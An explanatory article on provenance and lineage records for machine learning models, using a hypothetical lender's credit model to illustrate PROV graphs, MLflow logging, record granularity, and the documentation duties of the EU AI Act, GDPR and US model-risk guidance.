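# Machine-readable provenance and lineage records for machine learning models in compliance and audit

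## What a provenance record of a model contains

A provenance record of a machine learning model is a structured account of the data, code, settings, actions and people that produced it, in a form that software can query. Training software adjusts a large set of numbers until they fit a body of examples, then saves the numbers to a file. That file does not list the examples, name the person who chose them, or show whether anyone tested the result, so those facts have to come from elsewhere. People often track them by hand, which *Provenance Data in the Machine Learning Lifecycle in Computational Science and Engineering* (Souza, Azevedo and colleagues, 2019) describes as slow and error-prone.

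*PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines provenance as a record of who and what had a part in making, shaping or delivering a thing or piece of data. The definition is not specific to machine learning, and its examples include paintings, cars and web pages. PROV-DM is the data model behind PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for exchanging provenance records between systems. Lineage is narrower than provenance and means the chain of derivation within the record, from a model back to its sources or from a source forward to its models.

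### The credit model M7

M7 is a hypothetical lender's model for predicting whether an applicant will fail to repay a loan. Its training data, D3, is a table of 40,000 past loan applications, with one application per row and 12 columns. The columns are `national_id`, `postcode`, nine others such as income and loan amount, and the label `defaulted`, which is the outcome M7 learns to predict.

A preparation script calculates the share of applicants in D3 who defaulted in each postcode and writes it to a new column, `area_default_rate`. It then drops `postcode` and `national_id`, leaving the label and ten features, the columns that the model takes as input. Jonas Beck, an engineer at the lender, trains M7 on the prepared table in run R17 and tests it on D4, a separate table of 10,000 rows in the same prepared form. Ruth Adler, the lender's validator, reads the test report and approves the model.

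M7's training table no longer contains the postcode, but the postcode still influences M7 through `area_default_rate`. A record that omits this is much less useful to anyone checking the model for unfairness between neighbourhoods.

### Runs, artifacts, commits and versions

Much of the working vocabulary comes from tools, above all MLflow, a widely used open-source program for logging training work. In MLflow's documentation, a run is one execution of a piece of data science code, such as launching a training script once. MLflow stores each run's settings, measurements such as accuracy, start and end times, and output files, known in MLflow as artifacts. A broader definition is more useful for provenance, where an artifact is any stored item in a model's history, including D3, the preparation script and the test report.

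Engineers edit training scripts all the time, so the record needs to identify the exact version of the code behind R17. Git, the usual tool for keeping versions of code, saves a snapshot of all the files in a project as a commit. It identifies each commit by a hash, a short value computed from the content, which in practice changes whenever the content changes. The hashes described in Git's handbook are 40 characters long, and people usually quote the first few. R17 ran from commit `4f2a9c1`, and anyone with access to the lender's code can fetch exactly those files.

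Datasets can be hashed too, but the hash may not cover all the data. MLflow computes a "digest" for each dataset it logs, and its documentation lists different methods for different kinds of dataset. For an ordinary table, the digest depends on content and structure. For a dataset logged only by description, it depends on the name, source and column layout, and MLflow never reads the data. For large evaluation datasets, it depends on sample rows, which MLflow's code takes from the start and end of the table. If Beck logs D4 in this last way and somebody later alters row 5,000, the digest stays the same. Databricks' *Log Inputs*, a reference page for a hosted version of MLflow, warns that a dataset's logged source may not exactly reproduce the dataset if someone transformed the data before use. This applies to R17 if its log points to the file that holds D3, because M7 was trained on the prepared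 table.

A model registry is a central store of finished models. In MLflow's registry, the first model under a given name becomes version 1, each later one takes the next number, and each version links back to the run that produced it. M7 is version 7 of a registered model called `credit`. Users can also give a version an alias such as `champion`, which they can later move to another version, and add tags such as `validation_status:approved`. Aliases and tags are useful in daily work but weak as evidence. A note that "the champion model passed review in March" is useful only once someone establishes which version was champion in March, and the tag by itself doesn't include Adler's name or the report she read.

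Run logs and a registry cover a good part of M7's history but can easily miss the postcode step. In *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026) judge that MLflow and its competitors track dataset versions, model versions and training settings, but were not built to track preprocessing steps or feature-selection choices. The paper's list of what to keep is a fair picture of a full record. The data items are the source, the method and date of collection, the rules for including or excluding cases, each preprocessing step, the labelling, and the split between training and test data. The model items are the weights, the training settings, the optimisation algorithm, the source code, the software environment and the execution logs. The researchers also want a person and a date recorded for many of the data items.

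### M7's history as a graph

PROV arranges such facts as a graph with three types of node. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity, and may be a person, an organisation or software. The listing below shows M7's history in PROV-N, the standard's human-readable notation. The text after each double slash is a comment.

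```
entity(D3)                  // 40,000 applications, 12 columns
entity(code_4f2a9c1)        // the Git commit
entity(D3_features)         // ten features and the label
entity(M7)
entity(D4)                  // 10,000 test rows
entity(test_report)
entity(approval)

activity(prepare)
activity(R17)
activity(test)
activity(approve)

agent(Jonas_Beck)
agent(Ruth_Adler)

used(prepare, D3)
used(prepare, code_4f2a9c1)
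wasGeneratedBy(D3_features, prepare)
wasDerivedFrom(D3_features, D3)

used(R17, D3_features)
used(R17, code_4f2a9c1)
wasGeneratedBy(M7, R17)
wasDerivedFrom(M7, D3_features)
wasAssociatedWith(R17, Jonas_Beck)

used(test, M7)
used(test, D4)
wasGeneratedBy(test_report, test)
wasAssociatedWith(test, Jonas_Beck)

used(approve, M7)
used(approve, test_report)
wasGeneratedBy(approval, approve)
wasAssociatedWith(approve, Ruth_Adler)
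```

Four relations connect the parts of the record. `used` links an activity to an entity it drew on, `wasGeneratedBy` links a new entity to the activity that produced it, `wasDerivedFrom` links an entity to an earlier one that affected it, and `wasAssociatedWith` links an activity to an agent with a role in it. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) explains that in drawings of such graphs, the arrows for use and generation point from the future to the past. Each version of a thing can be its own entity, so if Beck retrains the model on newer data, the result is a new node, M8, and M7's history stays the same. The standard also has optional places for times, roles, and the plan an agent followed. It has no terms of its own for things like training settings, so several groups have extended it for machine learning.

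`wasDerivedFrom` cannbe inferred from `used` and `wasGeneratedBy`, because a chain of use and generation is necessary for derivation but not sufficient. Moreau and Missier illustrate this with a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painting activity used the paint, but the picture does not derive from it. Similarly, R17 might open a settings file meant for another model and ignore its contents. PROV does not specify how to decide whether derivation took place, so each `wasDerivedFrom` line in M7's record is a claim by the person or program that wrote it.

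### Tracing backwards and forwards

The search for what made M7 starts at M7 and follows the relations as written. R17 generated M7 using `D3_features` and commit `4f2a9c1`, and Beck ran R17. `D3_features` came from the preparation step, which used D3 and the same commit. The search ends at D3 because the record has nothing earlier.

This search never reaches D4, the test report or Adler, because they became involved only after M7 was created. To find out who approved M7, one has to search forwards from it.

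A search for everything that depends on D3 follows the relations in reverse, from D3 to the preparation step, `D3_features`, R17, M7, and then the test report and the approval. If another run had used the same prepared table, the search would also find its model. If the lender learns that several hundred labels in D3 are wrong, these are the items it needs to re-examine, including Adler's approval.

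Souza and colleagues give examples of both kinds of query from their work with seismic surveys for the oil and gas industry. One backward query starts from a trained model and returns the coordinates, oil basin and field of the seismic data in its training set. A forward query starts from a training set and returns the settings and test scores of the model with the lowest error.

PROV does not define derivation as transitive, so when M7 derives from `D3_features` and `D3_features` derives from D3, software searching the record cannot conclude that M7 derives from D3. For example, if the preparation script adds a column from another file and R17 ignores that column, `D3_features` derives from the file and M7 derives from `D3_features`, but nothing in the file affected M7. In January 2013 Paul Groth, replying to a user on behalf of the W3C working group, wrote that its members had failed to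 agree on whether derivation is transitive and had decided not to define it so. The group suggested that users who want a transitive relation could define their own, stricter one. It is safer to report the whole path and let the reader judge it.

### Granularity

All the links above join whole datasets. A reader can tell from them that M7 derives from D3, which contains national identity numbers, but not whether those numbers influenced M7. A record's level of detail, or granularity, determines which questions a reader can answer. For tables, there are four levels. The counts below are for the preparation step alone and assume that D3 covers 800 postcodes with 50 applicants in each.

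| Level | Example of a link | Links needed | A question it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | `D3_features` to D3 | 1 | Did the prepared table come from D3? |
| Column | `area_default_rate` to `postcode` | 12 | Does the postcode survive in any feature? |
| Row | one prepared row to the applications behind it | 2,000,000 | Whose prepared rows depend on this applicant? |
| Cell | one value to the values behind it | 4,400,000 | Which entries produced this figure? |

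At column level, ten columns pass through unchanged and `area_default_rate` depends on both `postcode` and `defaulted`, which makes 12 links. None of them leads to `national_id`, so these 12 links are enough to answer the question about identity numbers. The number of links rises sharply at row level, because each applicant's `area_default_rate` depends on all 50 applicants in the postcode. Row-level links matter if an applicant demands the removal of their data, because deleting one row can change a value in 49 others. At cell level, each of the 40,000 rates depends on 50 postcodes and 50 outcomes, which accounts for four million of the links.

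Finer records stop helping once training begins. R17 fitted M7 to all 40,000 rows together, so a link from M7 to one row can show only that the row was among the inputs. Estimating how much that row changed the model's parameters requires statistical methods. Code can also be recorded at different levels of detail, and Souza and colleagues list files, function calls with their arguments and outputs, blocks of code, and stack traces.

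### Model cards, decision logs and explanations of predictions

Three other kinds of material often accompany a provenance record. One is the model card, a short document, usually in prose, that describes a model's purpose, performance and limits. Only some of its content is provenance. Gil and Miles illustrate the distinction with the example of an image, whose size is metadata but not part of its history. The larger difference is that software cannot trace a sentence in a model card back to its evidence. M7's card might include the statement "postcode is not an input to this model". This is true of the ten features, but it would mislead most readers because `area_default_rate` is derived from `postcode`. A column-level record lets a reader trace that link in one step.

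Logs of a deployed system's decisions cover a later period. For M7 they would hold each new applicant's details, the score, the decision and the time. For this reason, *ML Lineage for trustworthy machine learning systems* (Raatikainen, Souris and colleagues, 2024) separates the level of the model from the level of the prediction, while keeping the two connected. A version number in every log entry can be enough to link them. Without that link, an investigator examining a disputed refusal from last spring cannot tell which model's history to consult.

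Methods such as SHAP explain single predictions by dividing a score among the features. SHAP might show that `area_default_rate` contributed most to the rejection of one person's application, but it doesn't show where `area_default_rate` came from. In *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2020) class these two concerns separately. Explainability technologies interpret a system's outcomes for the people concerned, while auditability technologies let third parties and regulators supervise or challenge a model.

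A provenance record can be enough to simulate a very simple model. Vonderhaar and colleagues saved the data, preprocessing steps and final formula of a one-variable linear regression, then repeated the steps in Excel and got the same line. For a model too complex to simulate, they had to generate explanations by a separate method and store those in the record. They state that provenance does not replace such methods.

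### Two uses

People consult provenance records to explain where something came from and to check whether its makers followed the rules. Gil and Miles illustrate the first use with Betty, a blogger who suspects a mistake in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. She retrieves the chart's provenance and finds the government dataset behind it, the step that grouped the figures by region, and the name of the man who did the work. A refused applicant, or an engineer who inherits M7, is in much the same position and needs the path from M7 to D3 explained in words they can follow, including the part about postcodes.

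Moreau and Missier sketch a record that W3C could keep for its auditors' compliance checks. W3C's rules require a publication request before every working draft, so an auditor looks in the graph for each draft's request. A lender's rule, whether its own or one imposed by law, can take the same form. For example, a rule might require someone other than the trainer to approve each model, based on a test with data that training did not use. M7 passes this check because its graph associates Beck with R17 and Adler with the approval, the approval used the test report, and the backward search from M7 never reaches the test data, D4. But the graph has no history for D4. If Beck had drawn those 10,000 rows from D3, the search would still not reach D4 and M7 would still pass, so checking a rule about test data requires a record of D4's origin as well as its name.

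## Which laws and rules need which facts

M7's record so far includes the test data, D4, but not where D4's 10,000 rows came from. PROV allows this omission because it specifies how to record history and lets users choose which facts to include. Anyone who builds records for compliance must base that choice on the rules that apply to the model. For a lender in the European Union, these are mainly the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. Banks in the United States have supervisory guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from relying on a model's output.

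### High-risk systems and their dates

Most of the AI Act's requirements apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment and M7's purpose, assessing people's creditworthiness. Annex I covers AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Most duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The lender built M7 for its own use, so it is both the provider and the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system.

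The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start of the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses with the December 2027 date, so that date applies to M7.

Systems already in service on that date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If M7 entered service in 2026 and the lender made no changes to it, the high-risk duties would not apply. The Omnibus does not settle whether retraining the same design on newer applications is a significant change. A lender that relies on the exemption therefore needs provenance records that include the date M7 first entered service and every change since.

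### Data and development

Article 10 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers the data that providers use to train, validate and test a high-risk system. It requires suitable practices for collecting and preparing data, including labelling, cleaning and aggregation. Providers must consider where the data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. They must also examine their assumptions about what the data measures and check for possible biases and gaps.

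Much of this concerns events that happened before anyone wrote training code. The lender first collected D3 through its application system to decide on loans. Someone defined `defaulted`, perhaps as three missed payments, and a different definition would have produced different labels. D3 has no outcomes for people the lender refused, because the lender can observe a default only on a loan it granted. This gap would not appear in any run log. Calculating `area_default_rate` is an aggregation, so the postcode step falls within Article 10.

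Article 10 regulates practices, and Article 11 creates the duty to document them. *Article 11*, as published on the European Commission's AI Act website, requires the provider to write the technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into service and to keep it up to date. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must supply.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. They include the steps taken to develop the system, the main design choices and the reasons for them, any pre-trained systems or tools from third parties, and the computing resources used. Where relevant, the provider must describe the training data's provenance and how it obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned the data. For testing, the annex requires information about the test data, the metrics used, the test logs, and reports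 "dated and signed by the responsible persons". The provider must also describe how the system's version relates to earlier versions and any relevant changes over the system's life.

M7's graph falls short of this. It has no dates and no link from version 7 to version 6. It associates Beck with the test, but that record would not count as Beck's signature. It also doesn't record why the lender chose a postcode average over alternatives such as dropping location altogether. The Commission can amend Annex IV as technology changes, so a database built rigidly around today's list will need rework.

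The lender needs to record more facts if it checks M7 for bias using sensitive data such as ethnicity. Article 4a, which the European Union added through the Omnibus, allows this only when other data, including synthetic data, would not work. The lender has to write down why the processing was strictly necessary, document access to the data, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends, whichever comes first. The record should therefore still show, after the deletion, that the test took place, who had access and when the data were deleted.

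### Operating logs and retention periods

Article 12 of the AI Act, headed "Record-keeping", covers the system in operation, not its training history. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically over its lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after release and how it is used. MLflow's log of R17 cannot satisfy this requirement, however detailed, because R17 ended before M7 scored anyone.

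Article 12 gives a minimum list of log fields only for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). The list includes the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. The lender has to choose its own fields for M7, and could reasonably start with a time, an input reference, a score, a decision and a model version.

The Act sets different retention periods for documentation and logs:

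- Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, the quality-management documentation and the declaration of conformity for ten years after the system enters the market or service. If M7 entered service on 1 March 2028, the period would end on 1 March 2038.
- Article 19 requires the provider to keep operating logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

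Keeping logs for six months may not be enough for a lender, since an applicant can dispute a refusal after that. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the technical documentation and logs with the files that financial services law already requires. Complying with the governance rules also meets most of Article 17's requirements for a quality-management system, except those on risk management, monitoring after release and incident reporting.

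Annex IV requires a description of D3, but Article 18 does not list the training data itself, and data protection law may oblige the lender to delete D3 years before 2038. The description has to make sense without the table, so it should include the columns, row count, dates and selection rules as well as a hash. Readers can use the hash to confirm that a surviving copy is the right one, but not to find out what was in a deleted table.

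### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, which can serve many tasks. Article 53 requires their providers to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Annex XI requires the technical documentation to cover the data's type and provenance, the number of data points, and how the provider obtained, selected, filtered and cleaned them. The documentation must also cover the training method, computing resources and energy use. Providers of free and open-source models need only the copyright policy and the public summary, unless the model poses systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models.

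These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The summary is the only part of this provenance that the public can read. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for published examples in January 2026, before enforcement began. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller providers, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that was not presented as the required summary. They scored all five on 242 questions about the document and its contents, weighted by importance. The Swiss model family Apertus did best, with 92.9% for transparency, and three others scored between 82.5% and 88.0%. The Phi-4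 document scored 33.3% and left out the part about user data.

The scores measure how well providers completed the Commission's template, and the researchers did not inspect the training data behind the answers. Bria, an image-model company, got full marks in several sections partly because it reported using only licensed data, about which the template asks little. Two summaries also show how gaps in lineage can arise between companies. Bielik is a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model, but the researchers found no summary from Mistral. SmolLM3's summary describes a modified model without giving details of the earlier one. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend a field that links to the base model's summary or explains why there is none.

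This problem is more serious for companies that build high-risk systems on someone else's model. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into questions for developers. They found that a company using another company's closed model may be unable to get the technical information it needs to answer them, although it remains responsible for the finished system. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing what information and access the supplier will provide. A lender in that position should link the agreement to the model's record and mark the facts it could not obtain as missing.

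### Personal data

Several GDPR duties are hard to meet without lineage, though the regulation never uses the word. Under Article 5, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, called the controller, must be able to demonstrate that it follows the law's principles. These include using data only for compatible purposes and keeping them in identifiable form no longer than necessary. The lender collected D3 to decide on loans and then used it to train M7, so the lender needs a record of both purposes and of its legal grounds for the second.

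Article 15 gives people access to their data, the purposes of processing, and the source of any data that did not come from them. For certain automated decisions, they can also get meaningful information about the logic involved. Article 17 lets them demand erasure in some circumstances, such as when the data are no longer necessary, with exceptions that include legal obligations and legal claims.

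Suppose an applicant whose loan is in D3 makes both requests. A search for her `national_id` finds her row in D3 but not her row in the prepared table, because the preparation script dropped that column. The prepared row still contains her income and loan amount, and to find it the lender needs a row-level link or a shared key between the two tables. Such a link leads back to a named person, so it is also personal data and needs its own access limits and deletion date. Deleting it is difficult if the lender keeps its records in a ledger that nobody can alter.

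After erasing her data from the tables, the lender still has to decide what to do about M7. The GDPR does not mention trained models, and the answer depends partly on whether anyone could recover her data from M7's parameters. The lender can use lineage records to find which models trained on her row, but not to determine whether her data is recoverable.

### US bank guidance

SR 11-7, issued in 2011, was the main US reference on model risk until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The regulators also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Compliance checklists that still cite SR 11-7 or the 1997 bulletin are out of date.

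The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI but covers conventional statistical models like M7. A provenance record can support the practices that the guidance describes as sound. In that description, validators assess and document the model's design, including the choice of data, and review the developers' tests. Objective experts challenge the model throughout its life, and they have enough independence and standing to bring about changes. The bank keeps an inventory of its models and is clear about who is responsible for each activity.

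The 2026 guidance is not binding. It states that failure to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism, though regulators may still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices caused by poor model risk management. It also says little about documentation. SR 11-7 called for enough detail that people unfamiliar with a model could understand its operation, limits and assumptions, whereas the 2026 text says that adequate documentation helps with continuity and with tracking recommendations. A US bank has good practical reasons to keep M7's lineage, but it can no longer cite this guidance as a detailed specification.

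### The duties applied to M7

The table turns these rules into facts for M7's record. The last row would apply if the lender were a large US bank.

| Duty | Question about M7 | Fact needed | Where the fact arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, transition rule | Do the high-risk duties apply yet? | Date of first use; later design changes | Release process |
| Article 10 | Where did D3 come from, and why did the lender collect it? | Source system, dates, original purpose, selection rules | Application system, before training |
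| Article 10 | What counts as a default? | Definition of the label and the date of each outcome | Loan accounts and credit policy |
| Article 10, Annex IV | What happened to the postcode? | Columns used, created and dropped | Preparation script at `4f2a9c1` |
| Annex IV | How did Beck train M7, and why that way? | Settings, software versions, computing resources, reasons | R17; the reasons come from Beck |
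| Annex IV | Who stands behind the test? | Origin of D4, results, date, signature | Test run and the person who signs |
| Annex IV | What changed since version 6? | Link to version 6, description of changes | Model registry and Beck |
| Articles 12 and 19 | Which version scored this applicant? | Time, version, input reference, score | System in operation |
| Article 18 | How long must the file stay available? | Start and end of the ten years | Release process |
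| GDPR, access and erasure | Where are this person's data? | Matching rows, copies, sources, deletions | Data stores and preparation script |
| US guidance | Who challenged the model, and how independently? | Reviewer, role, findings, response | Adler's review |

Logging R17 thoroughly would supply only a small part of this. The people who run the loan accounts know what the label means, and the reasons for design choices may go unrecorded unless someone asks Beck. Some facts are also harder to collect later. The lender can still compute a hash of D3 next year if the file survives, but by then everyone may have forgotten why the selection rules left out certain applications.

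### From legal duties to checks

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) divides the Act's demands into eleven requirements and lists verification methods for each. A method is either a control, which examines a process or document, or a test, which examines the system's behaviour. For data provenance, the assessor checks that the provider logs data transformations and tracks dataset versions and column changes. For record-keeping, the assessor also checks for full lineage of models and datasets, and for retention and deletion policies.

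These provenance checks are all controls, so an assessor could confirm that the lender logs its transformations without finding out whether the log for `area_default_rate` is correct. The mapping also goes beyond the wording of the law. The check on logging transformations comes from a manual for auditors, and the researchers present their breakdown as one reasonable interpretation among several. The mapping could mislead in one place, where it puts the retention of automatic logs under Article 18. That duty is in Article 19, which sets a six-month minimum, and a lender that confused the two might keep every applicant's log for ten years.

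Harmonised standards should eventually provide firmer answers. These are European technical standards written to support a law, and a provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity once the EU's Official Journal has published the standard's reference. Buscemi and colleagues described the drafts on risk management (prEN 18228) and quality management (prEN 18286) as unfinished in 2025, and in July 2026 the European Union gave the standards' delay as a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. For operating logs, the mapping cites ISO/IEC 24970, the international work on AI system logging. An international standard does not carry the presumption by itself, and one about operating logs would not cover M7's training history.

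Annex IV requires the provider to list any harmonised standards it applied or, if it applied none, to describe in detail how it met the requirements. That description belongs in M7's record, along with the edition of any other standard the provider used.

### Records or documents

None of these texts requires a PROV graph or specifies a file format for a model's history. Article 11 of the AI Act requires information in "a clear and comprehensive form", which a well-organised set of documents can satisfy. The GDPR gives people a right to some of their data in machine-readable form, but this right covers data they provided, not the history of a model trained on that data. The most prescriptive format under the AI Act is the template for public training summaries, which is a six-page word-processor file.

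Article 77 comes closest to requiring machine-readable records. Since the Omnibus, it has entitled public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, to obtain documentation from the market surveillance authority in a "machine-readable format". That authority can request the material from the provider. The article does not prescribe a structure, so a text file might qualify, and a lender could comply without recording any link between M7 and D3.

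It can be reasonable to keep compliance records as written documents instead of machine-readable ones. Conformity assessors have to understand the system, and a design rationale is easier to follow in paragraphs than in a graph. A lender that retrains M7 every two years would accumulate five versions in a decade, and a careful engineer could keep a good file on each. A provenance system for so few versions might well cost more to build and maintain than it saved.

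With monthly retraining there would be 120 versions. If several hundred labels in D3 turned out to be wrong, someone would have to read the files to find the affected models, whereas a search of linked records could list them at once. The origin of D3 also matters for Article 10, Annex IV and the GDPR, and three separately written accounts of it are likely to become inconsistent. Blankvoort and colleagues found that free-text fields in the public summaries produced answers in such different forms that comparing them took considerable extra work. They recommend more structured questions about versions, dates and links to earlier summaries.

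Public models and datasets also often lack good documentation. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched more than four million cards, the pages that describe models and datasets on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing them. Few cards mentioned the Act, and the compliance statements mostly concerned who was responsible, with little about how anyone had complied. The paper also cites an analysis of 11,682 popular dataset cards, of which only 3.47% described the source data. Many of these projects have no duty under Article 10, so the figure does not measure lawbreaking, but it suggests that a lender who uses a public dataset will often have to establish its origin from scratch.

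In *TechOps*, Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025) offer something between the two. They judged that earlier templates did not cover the whole life of a system in the detail the Act requires, so they wrote separate ones for data, models and applications. Each refers to the others instead of repeating their contents, so M7's document would point to D3's. Each version is fixed once written, so a reader can recover what the lender stated at the time. The data template also lists known uses, and teams that train on a dataset can add their models to the list. The researchers revised the templates with feedback from developers, lawyers and managers, and tried them on a skin-tone dataset, an image model and a safety system for construction sites. This is decent evidence that people can fill in the templates, but it does not show that an authority would accept the result.

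For M7, it makes sense to store identifiers, dates, versions, links and signatures as structured data and to generate the routine parts of the Annex IV file from them. Software can then check some duties, such as whether every test report has a date. Beck's reason for replacing the postcode with an average still has to be written in prose by Beck and attached to the preparation step and the script version it explains.

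## Recording training and testing as they happen

Many of the identifiers, versions and links in M7's record are easiest to collect while the code is running, because the prepared table may exist only in the server's memory and an engineer may upgrade the server's software a week later. Recording these facts during execution is called run-time capture. What gets missed depends largely on whether the engineer has to request each record or the library or storage system creates it.

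### Logging calls in MLflow

MLflow's basic method is the logging call, a line in the script that sends one fact to the log. `log_param` stores a setting, `log_metric` a measurement, and `log_input` a description of a dataset. If a developer forgets a call, the fact is missing from the log, and a later reader can't tell whether it was left out by mistake or didn't apply.

Automatic logging needs less discipline. Beck adds one line to the script, and MLflow creates a record whenever the script fits a model. According to a copy of MLflow's README on Ecosyste.ms, the record includes the training dataset, settings, performance metrics, the model and its software dependencies. Because MLflow creates the record when the script fits the model, it leaves out earlier data processing, such as calculating the postcode average for M7. *Gypscie* (2026) describes a system for managing models and datasets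 across platforms. The system uses automatic logging for metrics at each epoch (one pass through the training data) and stores the history of datasets in its own database.

Earlier versions of MLflow organised everything around runs. According to MLflow's announcement, version 3 gives a trained model its own record, called a logged model. Microsoft's *MLflow 3 in Fabric Data Science* says this record links to the source run, code, configuration, parameters, metrics and datasets. Databricks' *Track and compare models using MLflow Logged Models* explains that a training run has the model as an output and an evaluation run has it as an input. A search for M7's model ID would therefore return both R17 and the test on D4. According to Microsoft, users can also search for models by their score on a dataset with a particular name and digest.

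Pina (2025) writes in *DLProv* that MLflow lacks native support for provenance traces and relationships. This criticism is partly out of date, because the links in version 3 connect training with testing, but tracing the steps before training is still a problem. An example in MLflow's documentation logs a raw table, a cleaned table and a feature table in separate runs, then compares their row and column counts. Only the names the programmer chose indicate that one table came from another.

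### The log of R17

Suppose that Beck trains M7 with scikit-learn, a common Python library, and that the prepared table is in memory under the name `prepared`. The script turns on automatic logging for everything except the dataset, which Beck logs explicitly:

```
mlflow.sklearn.autolog(log_datasets=False)

table = mlflow.data.from_pandas(
    prepared, source="/data/applications.csv",
    name="D3_features", targets="defaulted")

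with mlflow.start_run(run_name="R17"):
    mlflow.log_input(table, context="training")
    model.fit(prepared[features], prepared["defaulted"])
```

MathWorks' *MLflow MATLAB Fluent API*, which MathWorks generated from the documentation of MLflow 3.10.1, divides a run's record into basic information, logged data (parameters, tags and metrics) and inputs. For R17 the main fields would look roughly like this:

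| Field | R17's entry | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end | 14:02:10 to 14:02:52 | When the preparation took place |
| User tag | `jbeck` | Whether Beck or a scheduled job under Beck's login started the run |
| Commit tag | `4f2a9c1` | Any edits that Beck had not yet committed |
| Parameters | `learning_rate` 0.1, `max_depth` 3 | Why Beck chose them |
| Metrics | Training accuracy 0.93 | The result on D4, which belongs to the test run |
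| Dataset name | `D3_features` | Any guarantee that nobody reuses the name |
| Dataset digest | `8c1f07be` | The data, which nobody can recover from a hash |
| Dataset source | `/data/applications.csv` | The file's contents at the time of the run |
| Schema | 11 columns and their types | The link from `area_default_rate` to `postcode` |
| Profile | 40,000 rows, 440,000 elements | How the lender selected the applicants |
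| Context tag | `training` | Where the test data came from |
| Output | Model ID for M7 | Adler's approval |

The source field is the weakest because it holds a path, and MLflow's function for reloading a logged dataset fetches whatever is at that path now. If a colleague overwrites `applications.csv` with newer applications in June, anyone who reloads R17's data in July gets the June file.

Normally a reader could detect a change to the file by comparing digests. Here the recorded digest is of the prepared table, but the path leads to the raw one, so the digests would differ even if the file were unchanged. To check the file, someone has to run the preparation script from commit `4f2a9c1` on it and compare the digest of the result with the recorded one. A mismatch would suggest that the file has changed, but recovering the original D3 would still require a backup.

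Beck can avoid most of this by saving the prepared table where nobody may overwrite it and logging that path. With Delta Lake, a storage format that keeps earlier versions of a table, the logged path can include a version number. The digest also needs care, because MLflow's source code lets the caller supply a value in place of the one MLflow would calculate. A full hash of the saved file, which Beck could log as a parameter, would be easier for an auditor to verify.

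### Libraries that write PROV

Some libraries record a run directly as a PROV graph. One is yProv4ML (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025), whose calls are modelled on MLflow's. The script calls `start_run`, logs parameters, metrics and files, and then calls `end_run`, when yProv4ML writes everything to a file in PROV-JSON, a JSON form of the standard. If training runs as several processes, each writes its own file, and a further PROV collection can link them.

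yProv4ML also saves the required libraries and the environment variables without a call for each. Environment variables often hold passwords, so a lender would have to filter them before giving the file to an auditor. The library is mainly for PyTorch, which engineers use to build neural networks, and its TensorFlow version has limited features. It would not suit R17 well unless Beck rewrote the training code.

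Vonderhaar and colleagues chose yProv4ML because they wanted to record preprocessing, but the engineer still has to log each step. In the example script from Padovani and colleagues, the record includes the image transformation because the programmer passed it to `log_param`. Beck could log a parameter called `area_default_rate` with the value "mean of defaulted by postcode". If Beck later changed the calculation and forgot to update that line, the record would be false, which is worse than having no entry.

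*Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025), by the same researchers, describes a newer version of yProv4ML that lets the user mark a logged item as an input. yProv4ML treats unmarked items as outputs. The graph records inputs with `used` and outputs with `wasGeneratedBy`, so if Beck logged the prepared table without marking it as an input, the graph would show R17 generating its own training data. The researchers are also developing a plug-in for MLflow.

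DLProv, Pina's own tool, requires more work from the programmer. The script has to define each step as a task, name the earlier task it depends on, and mark where it begins and ends. A callback, a function that the training library runs at set moments, records the loss, accuracy and elapsed time after each epoch. DLProv sends this data to a database during training, so engineers can query a run before it finishes. Once they have chosen a model, DLProv exports the model's history as a PROV document to be deployed with it.

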